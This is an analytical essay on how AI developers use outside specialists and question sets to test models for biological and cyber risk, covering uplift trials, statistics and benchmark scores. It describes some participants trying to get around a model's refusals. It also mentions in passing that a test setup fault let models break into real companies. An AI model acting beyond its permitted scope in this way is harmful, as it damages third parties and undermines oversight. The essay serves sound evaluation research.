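Another possibility is that he had seen earlier scores. The judges revised their scores at the two-day meeting, and the average fell by more than half a point. If operational scores fell further for the teams with a model than for the other teams, an early advantage could have shrunk. But an equal cut for every team would have left the gap unchanged, and Mouton and colleagues describe the revisions as modest. They did not publish the earlier scores, so nobody outside the project can check this.

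The final account deserves more weight because it includes scores and p-values for every comparison. The episode also suggests that Gryphon, which supplied two-fifths of the red teamers and a quarter of the judges, did not control how RAND reported the result. For about seven weeks, however, the senators and other readers of Casagrande's statement had a more alarming version of the result than the one RAND later published.

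### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment that tested people individually instead of in teams, which gave it 100 results to compare. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other half had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI called them students, although their median age was 25 and they were more educated and experienced than it had expected. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet and the other half to use only the internet, making four groups of 25.

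Each participant had up to five supervised hours to complete five written research tasks, one for each stage of developing a biological threat, from idea to release. Most needed about three hours, so participants spent roughly 300 hours in total, around a tenth of the time available to RAND's main teams.

People who do tasks like these learn things that OpenAI would prefer few people to know. Each task therefore concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the experts worked at a secure site without their phones. The company also deliberately limited the number of participants, because every repetition of the study, by OpenAI or another developer, would expose more people to the material. Cost also helps to keep these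 samples small.

Gryphon's biosecurity specialists wrote the five tasks and the marking rubrics. A Gryphon virologist with more than ten years' experience of assessing dangerous research marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second outside expert confirmed the marks. Gryphon also trained the participants and ran the ethics process, including informed consent. OpenAI supplied the model, the secure connection to it, the training material on using language models, and an automatic marker that checked the scores a third time. Casagrande is one of the 13 named authors.

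In the lock-picking example, Gryphon would be both the locksmith and the college, and OpenAI would be the engineer. An outsider's knowledge determined what this test measured and what counted as a good answer. OpenAI's engineers could not have run the test in this form on their own, and Gryphon needed OpenAI's model to run it.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it. The gains in completeness, meaning how many of the necessary details an answer contained, were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time, although its red team had reported that the model saved hours on some research.

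The experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but the two groups used different versions. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some of them spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals. The experts' larger gain may reflect their knowledge, their version of the model, or both.

### The correction and its critics

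OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. That conclusion depended on a correction for multiple comparisons, which guards against lucky results.

OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, among both experts and students, which makes 50 tests. If a model has no effect, a test at the usual 5% level has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm. If the 50 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 50 tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.001 to count as significant. OpenAI did not say how many tests it had counted.

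Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false positives but also makes real effects easier to miss. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought OpenAI had used the wrong statistical test. He argued that a correction for multiple comparisons suits researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works, but that a single test would have answered this study's obvious question of whether a model makes people more accurate. He guessed the mistake was inadvertent, but said it led OpenAI to underreport the risk.

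Marcus is probably right that total accuracy was the most important measure. But a researcher who picks one measure after seeing the results can also mislead, even if the choice looks obvious. Registering the choice in advance would remove the doubt, and Marcus called for a larger follow-up that would do this.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. One wrongly treats the results of the five tasks as independent. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five, which he compared to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did every task, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain a few more capable biologists, it would tend to come out ahead on all of them.

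He also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score of 8 that OpenAI had treated as a sign of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. But if five of the 50 experts were going to reach that score with or without the model, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

OpenAI partly agreed with its critics. It wrote that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, but that in a warning system, missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. It also admitted that it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous, and that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects.

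With 25 people in each group, one uncorrected test of the kind OpenAI used has, by a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). If the scores on a task had a standard deviation of two points, the true gain would have to be about 1.4 points for the test to have that chance. With the p-value limit at 0.001, it would have to be more than two points. The experts' average gain of 0.88 points was well below both figures, so the lack of significant results on the separate tasks was close to what one would expect even if GPT-4 did help.

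The marking rules may have hidden some progress too. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for accuracy on the later ones. OpenAI reasoned that failing a basic step would stop a real attacker from going further. But Walsh (2024), in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that someone who made one early mistake would score much like someone who knew nothing. He thought researchers could learn more by looking at where people failed.

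Walsh also asked who should pay for such studies. By his account, experts alone cost OpenAI $100 an hour. Readers may suspect a conflict of interest if a developer pays, but researchers funded by a charity or university may not get the unreleased or modified models that make the test worth running. The two studies of January 2024 fit this pattern. RAND, working without a developer's money, tested models that often refused to help, while OpenAI could give its experts a version that did not refuse.

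### Anthropic's planning trials in 2025

Anthropic's later trials, which used newer models, had less reassuring results. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) describes the small study in which even the best plan still contained mistakes that would make it fail. The participants were Anthropic employees and outsiders from the company Sepal AI. In both groups, people with a recent Claude model seemed to do better than people with only the internet. However, employees are a poor substitute for novice attackers because they probably know how to get good answers from Claude.

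By September 2025, the advantage of having a model had grown. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts, whom Anthropic did not name, graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Participants with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

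Anthropic presented this as an update to RAND's result and attributed the difference to improvements in models since 2023. Those improvements probably explain a large part of the difference, but RAND's teams also used models that refused many of their questions, while Anthropic's participants used one with its safeguards removed. Measuring how much the models had improved would require testing both generations under the same conditions.

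The company ran these trials on its own models and presumably paid for them. Outside specialists graded the September plans, so they still supplied some of the judgement about what would work. The company has published less about who wrote the tasks than OpenAI did in 2024, and the public can't tell how much of the threat knowledge had by then moved from outside specialists to its own staff.

All the trials described so far ended with a written answer or plan, so they did not address Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that much of the necessary skill is tacit. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small experiment in a real laboratory, in which eight people carried out basic procedures. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested. The company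 acknowledged that eight people doing simple tasks could not establish this, and it agreed to help sponsor a larger study.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The study took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks without human guidance. The tasks used harmless materials but required skills also needed for dangerous work with viruses.

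Participants in the model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance. They chose the share of participants who completed all three central tasks. Registering it avoided a dispute like the one over OpenAI's statistics.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, and the models gave no visible uplift on this measure.

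So few people in either group finished that the trial was much less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. If models had doubled the odds of success, lifting the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

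Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). The gap was wider and statistically significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the kind of analysis that Walsh had wanted. For 21 of the steps, the completion rate was higher among people with models.

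The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. It still makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least for the models of mid-2025.

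The participants' behaviour suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Participants with models came to trust them less over the eight weeks, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. In one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. More practised users might have benefited more from the same models, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

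Outside specialists led this work more clearly than they had led any of the developers' own studies. Ten of the 12 authors came from Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial. One of the other two, Luca Righetti, worked at METR, formerly ARC Evals. AI developers still contributed some of the funding, through an industry body they had set up, the Frontier Model Forum. The other funders were two charities, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

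The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the ten-member advisory board, which also authorised publication. The two representatives could not have blocked an unwelcome result on their own, though a board without funders would have been more clearly independent.

Staff from six developers helped design and run the trial, as did people from RAND and SecureBio. Hong and colleagues thank Anthropic staff including Dillon Leet, who had been an author of OpenAI's study two years earlier. In a field this small, experience from one organisation's experiment can soon reach another organisation.

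Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on written biology tests, including one on which leading models outperform expert virologists. Beginners who had access to those models for eight weeks still completed the central tasks no more often than people with a search engine.

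## Biology question sets written by outside specialists

The laboratory trial in Cambridge took a summer and needed 153 volunteers, so no developer could repeat it for every new model. OpenAI alone had SecureBio test three flagship models between April and September 2026. For routine testing, developers use question sets, which are fixed lists of questions or tasks that come with a marking scheme and can be rerun on each model. Gryphon's rubric for Claude was an early example. By spring 2025, sets that software could mark made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article by Ho and Berg (2025) for the research organisation Epoch AI.

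### How specialists turn experience into a score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could teach beginners to bake sourdough bread. A baker would start with where beginners fail. Beginners can easily look up the ingredients, but many follow the recipe's times and don't notice that dough rises faster in a hot kitchen. Someone who had only read recipes might not think to test this.

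The baker then writes a question about a failed loaf. A recipe for a cool kitchen says to let the dough rise for four hours. A beginner follows it on a very hot day, the dough spreads across the tray, and the loaf comes out flat. Which of these statements are true?

- (a) The dough rose for too long.
- (b) More yeast would have helped.
- (c) A shorter rise would have helped.
- (d) The recipe's times suit any kitchen.

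The right answer is (a) and (c). Under strict marking, a person gets the point only for choosing exactly those two. There are 15 ways to choose at least one of the four statements, so a guesser has a 1 in 15 chance, compared with 1 in 4 if only one statement were true and the question asked for just one. The baker could also ask for a written answer and list what it must include, such as the effect of the heat, and what it must leave out, such as advice to add yeast. A second language model can apply that list once a baker has checked its marking.

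Other bakers then answer the question without seeing the key, and the writer corrects or drops it if they disagree. People who can't bake try the question with a search engine. If they succeed, the question is dropped, because anyone can already find the answer. Another group of bakers takes the finished test to provide a human baseline. The developer chooses a level in advance, such as the score that only the best fifth of bakers reach. It runs the model on the whole set several times, because the answers vary by chance, and compares the average score with that level.

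Whether a model's score raises concern can depend on which human score it is compared with. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reported a score of 72% on multiple-choice questions that the company had created with Gryphon. This was above the 63% that marked the top fifth of individual experts with doctorates, but below the 80% that the experts reached as a group, when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. A group usually beats most of its members because their separate mistakes cancel out. OpenAI later used the 80% figure as its warning level for this test, which let a model score higher before raising concern.

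The number of questions also limits how precise a score can be. One test of Claude Opus 4 had only 33 questions. If a model gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, compared with about five and a half for 322 questions. Running the model again doesn't reduce this margin, because it comes from which questions the writers chose. OpenAI warned that its published margins covered only the variation between attempts and could be too narrow for small sets. The problem is smaller when comparing two models on the same questions, because an unusually easy or hard selection affects both scores.

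### Who wrote the tests

Developers publish their results in the system cards that accompany new models. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic's March 2024 card for Claude 3 had several paragraphs on two or three biological evaluations, while the Claude 4 card, published about 15 months later, had more than ten pages.

In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had designed the questions and marking rubrics with Gryphon "due to their expertise working with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting". Experts and novices answered those questions using either the internet or a model. By February 2025, OpenAI was putting long-form questions it had designed with Gryphon directly to the model being tested. Another model, o1-preview, marked the answers, and a biosecurity expert checked the marking. OpenAI revised the rubric and the automatic marker in response to the expert's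 comments.

GPT-4.5 scored between 0% and 59% on the five stages those questions covered. After safety training it scored 0% on all of them, because it refused to answer.

The other four tests that OpenAI reported in detail for GPT-4.5 came from SecureBio or from published work. The earlier o1 model had already scored 86% on one of them, a public test of hazardous knowledge called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It had scored only about 24% on another, which tested finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for biology, had written these questions as multiple choice. OpenAI made them harder by asking for written answers, and had 19 scientists with doctorates take the new version.

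*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) lists the source of each ChemBio test in the spring 2025 model cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This makes it easier to compare who wrote the tests.

| Test | Source | Developers that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | All three |
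| Parts of LAB-Bench, on general laboratory biology | FutureHouse | All three; OpenAI used its rewritten version |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Gryphon and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Gryphon and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Deloitte | Anthropic |
| Long-form virology tasks | SecureBio | Anthropic |
| Creative biology | SecureBio | Anthropic |
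| Short computational biology tasks | Faculty and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| WMDP, biology and chemistry | Public benchmark | Google DeepMind |

None of these nine tests came from a developer's staff alone. Developers did produce some material themselves, including two internal evaluations that Ho and Berg counted at Google DeepMind. But for the tests closest to biological weapons, they relied on Gryphon, Deloitte (which had bought Gryphon's assets) and SecureBio. Faculty, a British AI company, worked on tasks that combined biology with computing, where Anthropic's engineers had more to contribute.

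OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the mix of tests had changed by September 2026. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra could help novices create known threats, which is the "high" level in the company's rules.

| Test | Source | Questions | Warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | SecureBio | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
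| Published laboratory procedures | FutureHouse, rewritten by OpenAI | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Gryphon and OpenAI | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI, with scientists it recruited | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Gryphon's questions were still in use more than two years after Deloitte bought the company. A question set records a specialist's judgement so that a developer can reuse it without the specialist, but it becomes outdated over time. OpenAI thought Gryphon's set might have become too easy and was considering retiring it, along with TroubleshootingBench.

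The result on Gryphon's set depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, a score of 63.3%. Another 16 answers were refusals or deliberately incomplete. Counting all 16 as correct raises the score to 90% (54 of 60), and leaving them out raises it to about 86% (38 of 44). Both adjusted scores are above the 80% level, while the unadjusted score is below it and would have looked reassuring. OpenAI used the most cautious method, counting the 16 as correct, which probably overstates what the model knows.

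TroubleshootingBench is the clearest case of a developer taking over work that a biosecurity firm might once have done. OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write down 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and write three questions about each. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more took the test to set an expert baseline.

Outsiders supplied even more of the material for the "critical" level, which covers helping experts create dangerous new threats. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, developed one test. Velocity Bio, which makes laboratory tests for drug discovery, supplied unpublished measurements for another, and OpenAI built two more on unpublished academic experiments. A survey of 14 outside experts also helped OpenAI choose the warning levels for the three new tests. Outsiders had thus begun to advise on how much ability was too much, but only for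 individual tests, and OpenAI made the final choice. Astra stayed below the warning level on all four tests.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the best-documented of these question sets. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover methods with both beneficial and harmful uses. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

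SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that its staff recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Each needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six years. The 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57, perhaps because some contributors had no questions left after the review.

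SecureBio then had 36 experts answer questions from their own areas of expertise, and they averaged 22.1%. In the results SecureBio published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert.

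The virologists' average of 22.1% understates how often they are right about their own work, because each question has between four and ten statements and the strict marking scheme gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. If an expert judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78^6, or about 23%. A model that is right about 91% of the time on each statement would score about 57%. In this example, strict marking turns a 13-point advantage on single statements into a 34-point advantage on whole questions.

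An easier format can hide progress. For its o3 system card, OpenAI used an early version of the test and asked for only one correct statement per question. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested both models with its stricter format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI had adopted SecureBio's preferred format by the time it tested Astra.

SecureBio suggested that the experts did poorly because the answer key records what several virologists agreed on, and individual experts often disagree with it. The models were trained on papers, patents and online discussions by many specialists, so they may be better than any one person at predicting what the field would agree on. Such predictions are useful to someone with a failed experiment, who might otherwise ask several colleagues. Almost all the participants SecureBio questioned afterwards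 thought such a model would make them much more productive, although none was using one at work.

Scores have kept rising. In April 2026, SecureBio gave the test to an unreleased version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In September, OpenAI published SecureBio's result for Astra, which was 57.8%. SecureBio had excluded the questions that Astra refused, so this figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's own result of 55.8%.

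The experts' scores have not changed since 2025, and comparing models with them has become less informative. Once a model beats all 36 experts, a wider margin is little evidence of what it could do in a laboratory. SecureBio has written a second version of the test and several others that it keeps private, including one on pathogens that a panel considered especially worrying. On that test, Sol scored 66.5% and Astra 65.9%, so recent progress has been less even than it appears from the virology scores alone.

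### What a high score means

Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight developers in June 2025 and found that models had quickly approached the top score on most public question sets. The models had mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but two years later they scored clearly above them. Ho and Berg thought that a low score was good evidence of low risk, but that a high score was hard to interpret because a question set leaves out most of the complications of real work.

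Ho and Berg also found weaknesses in particular tests. The FutureHouse questions insert artificial mistakes into published procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Many WMDP questions resemble those in a science quiz, perhaps because researchers designed the set partly to help remove hazardous knowledge from models. They considered SecureBio's virology test much more informative than either, since it concentrates on practical knowledge that is hard to find.

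The private tests might be better, but outsiders can't tell. Ho and Berg gave an example from a planning trial in the Claude Opus 4 card. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and Anthropic had set its level of concern at five times that score, or 125%, without saying whether a score could go above 100%. Ho and Berg accepted that some details might help an attacker, but many of the missing ones, such as the range of a scale, would not.

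Reed and colleagues found similar gaps when they compared the three spring 2025 cards with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed that summer. None of the cards included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic described Deloitte's 33 questions so briefly that a reader couldn't tell whether they tested memory or planning. The developers hadn't seen the standard when they wrote these cards. Two of its authors worked for SecureBio, so a leading supplier of tests helped decide how developers should report them.

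Even a perfect written test would miss some of the obstacles an attacker faces. Ho and Berg listed the need for physical skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory among these obstacles. They suspected that sceptics overstate the importance of physical skill, but thought only experiments in a real laboratory could settle the question. The trial by Hong and colleagues later supported their caution.

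The developers have mostly conceded the point. Before the criticism came out, Anthropic wrote in the Claude 4 card that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. It was relying on a probabilistic model and had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. OpenAI described its "high" rating for Astra as a precaution that further laboratory studies might change. Even SecureBio, which has an interest in selling tests, called the link between scores and real risk an open question in its annual account, *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026).

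The developers argue in their defence that the tests can no longer rule the danger out. Ho and Berg largely agreed, and thought Anthropic was justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. This is a reasonable way to use an imperfect test, but it works only once, because after a model has passed the warning level, a higher score on the same questions can't show how much more dangerous its successor is.

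Anthropic called SecureBio's virology test saturated because its model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg disagreed, arguing that the best score at the time, 43.8%, was far from perfect and that errors in the answer key were unlikely to explain the gap. The best score later rose to 57.8%, which shows they were right that there was room to improve. Anthropic's complaint still has some merit, because nobody has established what the additional 14 points mean for an attacker.

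### How the reliance on outsiders changed

In its work for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, the consultancy Gryphon mostly wrote questions specifically for each client. SecureBio has moved towards selling the same tests to many developers. Mueller and Donoughe reported that SecureBio had licensed its evaluations to several developers, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had cited its work in their cards or risk policies. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described the virology test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", as quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*.

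Shared tests make comparison easier. Ho and Berg had complained that readers rarely learned how one company's model would do on another's private test. In June 2026, SecureBio opened a public dashboard of scores for nine companies' models, having tested all the models in the same way. But if many developers depend on the same few writers, a danger that one of them, such as SecureBio, overlooks could be missing from several system cards at once. There are other suppliers. For example, xAI names LatchBio among the outside evaluators that complement its own testing.

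Besides writing questions for developers, SecureBio recruits experts to provide baselines, checks the quality of tests and assesses models before release. In 2025 it supplied training data and lists of dangerous topics, which developers used to decide what to remove from their models' training text. Its income includes a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and grants from the Frontier Model Forum, so it does not depend entirely on fees from the companies whose models it tests.

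Over the same period, developers learned to do more of the work themselves. OpenAI can now run old question sets without their writers' help, mark the answers automatically, turn multiple-choice questions into harder ones and recruit scientists directly, so it depends less on any one biosecurity firm to test whether a model could help novices. It still needs people with laboratory experience to write the questions and to show how well humans do on them. I think that need matters more than whose name is on the finished test.

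OpenAI has probably come to rely more on outsiders for testing the most advanced abilities. While testing virology models, SecureBio found a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and began to wonder how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer reliable. OpenAI's newest tests avoid this problem by asking a model to predict the results of unpublished experiments. The answer key comes from laboratory measurements, which OpenAI obtained from a company and academic researchers who had already done the experiments.

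## Cyber exercises and who built them

Cyber tests are easier to mark than biology tests because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. This is partly why developers at first relied less on contractors for cyber tests. In 2024, OpenAI used Gryphon's biology questions but tested its models' hacking on competition puzzles, and one of its own employees checked which puzzles were hard enough. By 2026, however, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used the same contractor for some of their cyber tests, and a fault in the setup let their models break into real companies.

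### Flags and ranges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organiser hides a short piece of text, called the flag, in a computer system with deliberate weaknesses. Competitors solve the challenge by finding the flag. Contests range from high-school to professional level.

A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines. The attacker has to explore it, move between machines and reach a goal, such as a set of private records. In the lock-picking example, a capture-the-flag challenge is like a single lock on a workbench, and a range is like an office building where the burglar must also find the safe.

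To capture a flag, a model has to find and use a particular weakness. Succeeding on a range also takes planning and persistence, because each step depends on the earlier ones. If an attack takes eight steps and a model manages each one four times in five, it will complete the whole attack only about 17% of the time (0.8^8). A model can therefore do well on flags and still usually fail on a range.

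Repeated attempts also help a hacker more than a novice with biology questions, because the flag shows which attempt worked. A model that solves a challenge in 10% of its attempts has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Developers often count a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. This is a fair measure of what a patient attacker could do, although failed attempts on a real network might alert the defenders.

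### The challenge sets of 2024

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes testing GPT-4o on 172 challenges from hacking competitions. The model could use standard security software and had ten attempts at each challenge. It solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the university ones and 1% of the professional ones, which can only have been one or two challenges. OpenAI found that the model often started sensibly but failed to change its approach when its first plan didn't work.

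Four months later, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) explained how the company chose its challenges, of which there were just over a hundred. An "in-house cybersecurity expert" judged by hand whether each university or professional challenge was hard enough, meaning that a solver had to combine at least two steps and could not simply copy a textbook example. OpenAI waived this rule for the high-school challenges, which it did not use to rate risk. The o1 model had 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, twice as many as GPT-4o. OpenAI rated o1's cyber risk as low.

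Other testers used public sets of challenges. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested o1 on 40 publicly available challenges, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the results. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, and allowed the model five attempts at each.

| Tester | Model | Challenges | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 172 from competitions | High school 19%, university 0%, professional 1% |
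| OpenAI | o1 | Over 100 from competitions | High school 46%, university 13%, professional 13% |
| US AI Safety Institute | o1 | 40 public challenges | 45% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 public challenges (Cybench) | About a third |

These scores are hard to compare. o1 solved 13% of OpenAI's professional challenges but 45% of the institute's, probably in large part because the two sets were not equally difficult. Scores from small sets are also imprecise. The institute's set had 40 challenges, so o1's 45% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The best of the other models the institute tested solved 35%, only four fewer challenges than o1.

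OpenAI's o1-preview solved 25% of the university challenges and 16% of the professional ones, more than the newer o1 did. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions, so the scores partly reflected how well a model worked with the test software.

Progress on the public sets was clearer. In its March 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that in under a year Claude had gone from solving less than a quarter of a public set of challenges for high-school students to solving nearly all of it. On Cybench, the company's best model of a year earlier had solved about 5%. Because a model may have seen the solutions to public challenges in its training data, Anthropic also wrote its own, and the results convinced it that the improvement was real.

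Google DeepMind similarly combined public and private material. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, published in March 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini models on challenges the company wrote, a public set, and others from Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but saw early warning signs.

Meta's staff wrote CyberSecEval, a set of tests the company first released in December 2023. The first version measured how often a model wrote insecure code and how often it agreed to help with an attack, but not whether it could break into a system itself.

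### Security staff or public puzzles

Cyber and biology testing may have differed because developers already employed security engineers but had few people who knew about biological weapons. OpenAI's o1 card supports this. A single employee vetted the cyber challenges, and OpenAI credited no outside firm with work on them. For biology, it credited Gryphon with helping to write the questions and SecureBio with supplying about 350 more. It also brought in specialists from Signature Science, a firm that does national security work in the life sciences. They devised scenarios for designing new chemical or biological threats and rated o1's help as medium risk in 22 of 34 cases and low risk in the other 12. In a separate exercise, 46 biology experts compared the model's answers with human ones.

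Meta provides more direct evidence about staffing. For a study reported with its Llama 3 models in July 2024, the company recruited 62 volunteers from among its own employees to attempt hacking challenges with and without a model. It classed 31 of them as experts in offensive security, meaning they knew how to attack systems as well as defend them. A software company probably would not have 31 experts on biological weapons on its staff, and OpenAI had to recruit the biologists for its controlled study from outside.

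The staffing explanation doesn't easily fit the earliest case, however, because OpenAI hired outside cybersecurity experts to test GPT-4. Those experts probed the model in an open-ended way, and an outsider with varied experience of real attacks may well think of things that a company's own engineers would miss. One employee could supervise the later tests, which involved running a hundred puzzles and counting the flags.

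OpenAI's cyber tests also relied on outside specialists. The company chose the puzzles, but people it never hired had written them for hacking competitions. The puzzles put the writers' knowledge of how systems fail into a form that a developer could run and mark automatically. There are no public contests in building biological weapons, so OpenAI had to pay Gryphon for comparable expertise in biology.

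I think the supply of ready-made puzzles explains more of the difference than staffing does. Security engineers were still useful for rejecting easy puzzles, but OpenAI mentioned only one. Developers began to use more outsiders when they wanted tests that competitions could not supply. If staffing had been the main reason, they should have needed fewer outsiders as their teams grew.

### Outside builders for harder tests

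Anthropic worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on cyber ranges of about 50 machines. Claude could not complete an attack on these networks by itself, but it could when the researchers gave it Incalmo, a purpose-built set of software tools that handled the details of carrying out the model's simple instructions. With these tools, Claude and other models replicated an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

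Outside security researchers at Carnegie Mellon helped get the most out of the model, whereas in biology outsiders usually described the threat and the developer handled this elicitation. Experts in network attacks usually know how to write software, so their knowledge of the threat overlaps with the skills needed to work with the model much more than a virologist's does. One of Anthropic's researchers also helped develop the tools.

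Some elicitation remained too resource-intensive for outsiders. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them in areas such as biology and computer security. It asked outside assessors to review this work and changed its method in response. It did not ask them to repeat the retraining themselves because, it said, few organisations outside the major AI companies had the necessary infrastructure and technical expertise.

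Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, came to supply tests more often. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the firm on a range of cyber tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and that Opus 4 had improved notably over earlier models. OpenAI asked Irregular to test GPT-5. The firm used its own private set of challenges, scoring the model and closely examining what it did. It found that GPT-5 was better than earlier models at planning and carrying out several steps, but sometimes identified the right approach and then failed to follow it. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 was not yet a dependable tool for attackers.

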